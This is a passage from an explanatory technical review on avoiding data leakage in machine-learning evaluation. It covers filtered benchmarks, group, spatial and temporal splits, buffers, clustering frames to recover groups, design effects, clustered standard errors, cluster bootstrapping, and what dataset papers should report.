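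Filtering can remove regularities that a useful model should know, such as that dishwashers are about 90 cm tall. One of the rules deleted questions about objects close to the average size for their type, which weighted the test towards unusual objects. Easy questions also grew from 22% to 55% of all relative-direction questions, because the rules deleted most of the harder ones. Brown and colleagues therefore advise against treating the filtered set, VSI-Bench-Debiased, as a replacement for the original. Researchers now use it as a benchmark in its own right, for example in *ReTAC* (2026).

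The choice of filtering model also affects which questions are flagged. When Brown and colleagues ranked questions with two different language models, only 60% of the 1,000 most suspicious questions were the same. They recommend deleting questions in batches and repeating the test after each batch, since deletion can create new patterns. They had not repeated the test on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

Asadi and colleagues used a stricter filter, deleting every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of each of three benchmarks, but many of the deleted questions may have required the image. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one is right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³).

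The remaining questions are ones that all three models answered wrongly from the text alone. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. A model left out of the filtering would have an unfair advantage, because the questions it can answer from text alone would stay in the test, so Asadi and colleagues compare only the three models used in the filter. Filtering changed the order of these three on two benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 went from 8 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1 point behind, though a 1-point gap is well within chance for the 428 questions left.

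## How to build an independent split and report its uncertainty

Before splitting a dataset, developers should write down what will be new when people use the model, such as recordings, places, patients or dates. They should then keep each of those groups whole, so that all the data from one patient, for example, falls on the same side of the split.

Suppose a team films 10 river sites once a month from March to July and labels 200 frames from each video. That gives 50 videos and 10,000 frames, which the team could split in several ways:

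| Test set | Training set | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of frames | The other 80% | Accuracy on further frames from the same videos |
| One random video from each site | The other 40 videos | Accuracy on new recordings at the same sites in the same months |
| All 10 videos from two sites | The 40 videos from the other eight sites | Accuracy at new sites in the same months |
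| The 10 videos from July | The 40 videos from March to June | Accuracy at the same sites in the following month |
| The July videos from two sites | The 32 videos from the other eight sites, March to June | Accuracy at new sites in the following month |

The first four rows all have 8,000 training frames and 2,000 test frames, so readers cannot tell from the set sizes which claim a score supports. If the cameras will stay at these ten sites, the team should test on the July frames. If it wants to offer the model to people on other rivers, it should hold out sites, and preferably July as well. No split of these videos can show how well the model performs in winter.

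The validation set needs the same grouping as the test set. On KoNViD-1k, validation frames taken from the training videos hid that the network had begun to memorise.

### Group cross-validation

If the team holds out two of the ten sites, the score depends heavily on which two. Group cross-validation, which keeps each site within one part of the data, reduces this problem because every site is tested once. The team must train ten models with one site per part, or five with two. When a dataset has hundreds of groups, Baygin and colleagues suggest putting several in each part, because training one model per group would take a lot of compute.

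The team must also decide how to average the results. Suppose a model gets 95% of 9,000 frames right at one site and 55% of 1,000 frames at another. Pooling the frames gives 91%, the model's expected accuracy on a random frame from this collection. Averaging the two site scores gives 75%, which is a better estimate of its accuracy at a typical new site.

### Buffers in space and gaps in time

For maps and satellite images, developers can hold out whole blocks of land. Samples on either side of a block's edge are still neighbours, so developers usually discard the samples in a strip around the test block, called a buffer.

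*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) notes that developers set the buffer as a distance between the two sets, rather than basing it on how much of the surrounding image the model uses. A classifier that reads 9×9-pixel patches, for example, needs at least eight discarded pixels between the nearest training and test pixels, or their patches will overlap. Removing spatial autocorrelation can require a much wider buffer. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) derives mathematical guarantees for the accuracy of such tests and recommends a separation proportional to the distance over which the data are correlated.

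Buffers exclude a lot of data. With a 2 km buffer on every side, a test block 10 km square needs 96 km² of buffer for 100 km² of test area. A block 20 km square needs 176 km² for 400 km², so larger blocks waste less relative to their size. A buffer wider than the distances from training data that the model will face in use makes the test too pessimistic, as Linnenbrink and colleagues found for evenly spread data.

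A buffer can also change how methods compare. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) divided forest parcels into six spatial parts, with a median distance of 22 to 34 km between parcels in different parts. Even at those distances, adding buffers in a further test reduced the embeddings' lead over ordinary satellite measurements.

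A split by date also needs a gap, because the last training frame and the first test frame could otherwise be seconds apart. A gap of a few minutes separates bursts of pictures, but a parked car may stay for days and snow for weeks. The intended use can determine the length of the gap. For example, if labels take two weeks to arrive, the newest training data for a model in use will always be at least two weeks old, so the gap should be at least two weeks. A time gap does not replace holding out places if the claim is about new places, as Woo's results on MPI Sintel showed.

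### Images that belong to two groups

Groups can be linked, as when a video pans from one site to the next or a patient has scans at two hospitals. If there are few such links, developers can merge the linked groups or drop the images that connect them. Merging fails when links are widespread. For example, if one person appears at all ten sites, merging by person and site produces a single group, which can't be divided into independent training and test sets.

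The alternative is to hold out both properties and discard any data that shares only one of them with the test set. The last row of the table shows this split for sites and dates. Eight July videos share a date with the two test videos, and eight earlier videos share a site with them, so the team discards 16 of its 50 videos. It can test on all ten July videos by repeating the procedure with the other four pairs of sites.

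In a growing dataset, a new image can link a training group to a test group. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) sets a rule for this in an archive of British camera-trap images. Existing groups stay in their assigned split unless a new image creates such a link, in which case the whole merged group moves to training. This shrinks the test set but keeps it separate from the training data. If the merged group moved to the test set instead, earlier models would be tested on images they had trained on. No such link had yet arisen in the archive.

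### Splitting without identifiers

Some collections of video frames have lost the names of their source videos. Glazner, Tsfaty and colleagues (2025), in *Find the Leak, Fix the Split*, propose recovering the groups from the pictures:

1. Compute an embedding of each frame with a pretrained network.
2. Compress the embeddings to 256 numbers with PaCMAP, a method that tries to keep similar frames close together.
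3. Cluster the results with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and does not need to know the number of clusters in advance.
4. Assign each cluster as a whole to training, validation or test.

The clustering was tested on two datasets whose source videos are known. The main measure, the V-measure, is 1 if every cluster contains frames from only one video and all frames from each video fall in one cluster. DINOv3 embeddings scored 0.96 on ImageNet-VID, a set of videos with labelled objects, and 0.87 on UCF101. CLIP scored 0.92 and 0.75, and SIFT, an older hand-designed method, scored 0.81 and 0.57.

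These scores do not measure how much leakage would remain, because the V-measure combines two errors that affect the split differently. Dividing one video between two clusters can put it on both sides of the split, whereas putting two videos in one cluster does not harm independence. If every video were divided between two clusters, and 80% of clusters went randomly to training and 20% to test, about 32% of videos (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) would end up on both sides. HDBSCAN also leaves isolated frames outside all clusters, and these can leak if a program assigns them one by one. The results also depend on the clustering settings, and Glazner and colleagues had not yet measured how the method changes a detector's score.

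Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, made that measurement with a similar method. They keep the frames of each known video together, average their embeddings, and merge groups whose averages are similar. They then trained a small YOLO detector with a random validation set and with a clustered one, and compared each validation score with the score on a separate test set. The figures are mean average precision, in per cent:

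| Dataset | Random split: validation | Random split: test | Clustered split: validation | Clustered split: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads | 80.0 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Drone footage | 38.0 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 29.2 |
| Blood cells | 92.4 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.5 |

Clustering barely changed the test scores but brought the validation scores much closer to them. The remaining 7.5-point gap for wheat may be due to distribution shift, because the test images came from Asian regions absent from the training data. Patil and colleagues also report that clustering removed 98.5% of the near-duplicates between the training and validation sets of the drone footage. That figure is less convincing, because they searched for near-duplicates with the same kind of embedding they used for clustering. Both steps would miss any overlap that the embedding doesn't detect, such as one street filmed from two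 directions.

Identifiers are worth using even when only some images have them. Fergus could recover a camera code or timestamp for only 38% of 48,364 images, so he also grouped images by similarity. He linked two images if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, or if their perceptual hashes differed by at most 2 bits and the cosine similarity was at least 0.80. The hash rule included a cosine threshold because dark night pictures have similar hashes whatever they show. In the resulting split, no validation or test image had a close match in training, but 16% to 18% of them still shared a camera view with a training image. A score on this split therefore measures performance on new pictures from partly familiar cameras, and Fergus used images from another project for a broader test.

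### What a stricter split costs

When a dataset is split by group, the score usually varies more from one random split to the next. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection*, Kashyap and Wasu (2026) classified pairs of satellite image patches by whether a building had changed. Their 2,048 patches came from 128 scenes. Over repeated random splits, the average AUC was slightly lower when they split by scene (0.903) than when they split by patch (0.913), and the standard deviation across splits was higher (0.018 versus 0.011).

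Classes also become harder to balance, because developers cannot divide a group to even out the numbers. In the old-growth forest study, the share of old growth ranged from 14% to 29% between the six parts. This difference alone can change some scores. If a model finds 68% of old-growth parcels and wrongly flags 4% of the others, 73% of the parcels it flags will be old growth when the share is 14%, and 87% when the share is 29%.

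Rare classes need the most care because a species that occurs in only three groups cannot appear in every test fold of a five-fold cross-validation. Fergus assigned the rarest species first, starting with their smallest groups, so that common species could not fill the validation and test sets before the rare ones were assigned.

The held-out groups may be harder as well as new to the model. To separate the two effects, the river team could train two models on 32 earlier videos each and test both on the same July videos from two sites. The first model's training videos would all come from the other eight sites. The second would train on the eight earlier videos from the test sites and 24 of the 32 used for the first.

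### How many independent frames a test set is worth

Ten thousand frames from 50 videos contain far less information than 10,000 unrelated photographs. The design effect estimates how much less. If each video contributes m frames, and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two frames of the same video, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

effective number of frames = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

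where N is the actual number of frames. If ρ is 0, the frames are independent. If ρ is 1, the model gets each video entirely right or entirely wrong, and the effective number is the number of videos.

With m = 200 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so 10,000 frames carry the information of about 100 independent ones. For a score of 90%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.059,

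or about 6 points. Treating all 10,000 frames as independent would give 0.6 points.

Labelling more frames from the same videos hardly helps. With 50 videos and a within-video correlation ρ of 0.5, going from 20 to 200 frames per video raises the effective sample size only from 95 to 99.5, and no number of frames can raise it above 50/ρ, or 100. Spreading the same 10,000 labels over 100 videos would raise it to 198 and reduce the margin of error to about 4 points.

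These calculations treat the 50 videos as independent. The team has only ten sites, so the margin for a claim about new sites could be much wider. Baygin and colleagues advise treating the number of groups as the main sample size, partly because ρ is rarely known.

A clustered standard error avoids having to guess ρ. Let sᵢ be 1 if frame i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let s̄ be the average. Then

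SE = (1/N) √[Σ over videos (Σ over frames in the video (sᵢ − s̄))²].

A clustered standard error sums the deviations within each video before squaring the total, which gives more weight to videos in which many frames fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language-model tests with several questions about the same passage, and found that they could be three times as large as ordinary standard errors.

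### Resampling whole groups

Another way to get an interval is the cluster bootstrap, which also works for scores such as average precision that are not simple averages:

1. Draw 50 videos at random from the 50 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the score on all the frames of the drawn videos.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times.
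4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

To compare two models, score both on each draw and record the difference.

The choice of which groups to resample can change the conclusion. On 20,212 British camera-trap images, Fergus compared DeepFaune, a French-led species classifier, with a version he retrained for British wildlife. When he scored both on DeepFaune's broader species categories, the original was 2.6 points more accurate. Resampling image sequences gave an interval of 1.8 to 3.3 points. Resampling the volunteers who contributed the images, which roughly amounts to resampling sites, widened it to −0.2 to 4.6 points. The original's lead is therefore clear for new sequences from these contributors but uncertain for new sites. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because Fergus had to treat each sequence without a recorded contributor as a separate group.

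The bootstrap is unreliable when there are only a few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas also fail on small test sets. Baygin and colleagues give a constructed example of three hospitals with accuracies of 89%, 80% and 61%. A standard 95% interval for the average would run from about 41% to 112%, so they recommend showing the three results separately.

Neither method corrects for leakage. If test videos also appear in the training set, resampling them produces an interval around an inflated score. Resampling also leaves out the variation from retraining the model.

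### How leakage arises in practice

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at a car maker about leakage. All six who prepared data or built and tested models had encountered it, in academic projects or at work. One had pooled the images from all the company's recording vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. Another had found the same location, filmed while driving in different directions, on both sides of a split. A third had leaked data on purpose in a pilot study that was short of images, and the company never released the resulting model.

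A verification engineer blamed constant re-splitting for leaving no reliably new data. If a team redraws a random 80/20 split before each of three training rounds, 96% of the images in the third test set (1 − 0.2²) were in at least one earlier training set. This matters if the team continues training an earlier model or keeps design choices it made using those images.

Some of the engineers suspected a leak when a score looked too good, for example in driving situations with little training data. That can catch a large leak but would probably miss one that raises the score by two or three points. Others compared image embeddings or GPS positions. Their suggestions included splitting by time and location, checking new images for similarity before adding them, and keeping a fixed evaluation set from entirely different places.

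The interviews cannot show how common leakage is, since they cover ten people at one company. The participants said they had caught their leaks well before production, but they could not have reported leaks that nobody noticed.

Repeatedly using a fixed evaluation set to choose between models also inflates the selected model's score. Baygin and colleagues calculate that if a team tests 50 independent models, each with a true accuracy of 86%, on the same 200 cases, the best one will score 91.2% on average.

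### What a dataset paper should publish

Other researchers can check a split, or build a different one, if the paper and its files include:

- the claim that the test score is meant to support;
- a code for each image's video, site, patient or other group, along with its date;
- the number of images, groups and examples of each class in each part of the split;
- the number of test images with a counterpart in training, with the search method and threshold;
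- the splitting code, its random seed and the final file lists;
- scores on a loose and a strict split, with intervals from resampling groups;
- the model's prediction for each test image, so that others can recompute the scores.

Group codes can be random as long as all images from one group share the same code, so they don't have to reveal a patient's name or the location of a rare animal.

*TAO* (2020), a benchmark for tracking objects in video, is a good example of clear grouping rules for data drawn from several older collections. It keeps together videos from one YouTube user or channel, shots from one film, and recordings from one drive. It also names two collections for which it set no rule, so readers know where overlap could remain.

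Fergus's overlap count is also useful. He found that 1,039 of 21,640 evaluation images (4.8%) were exact copies of images in his archive, mostly ones in the training set. He removed every sequence that contained a copy, and also reported results for the 26 contributors with no copies. He states that the check could not find resized or recompressed copies.

*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* reports both a loose and a strict score. Reporting both keeps new results comparable with older papers and shows how much performance depends on groups seen in training. A paper that does this should state what in each test was absent from the training data, so that readers can choose the score that matches their use.
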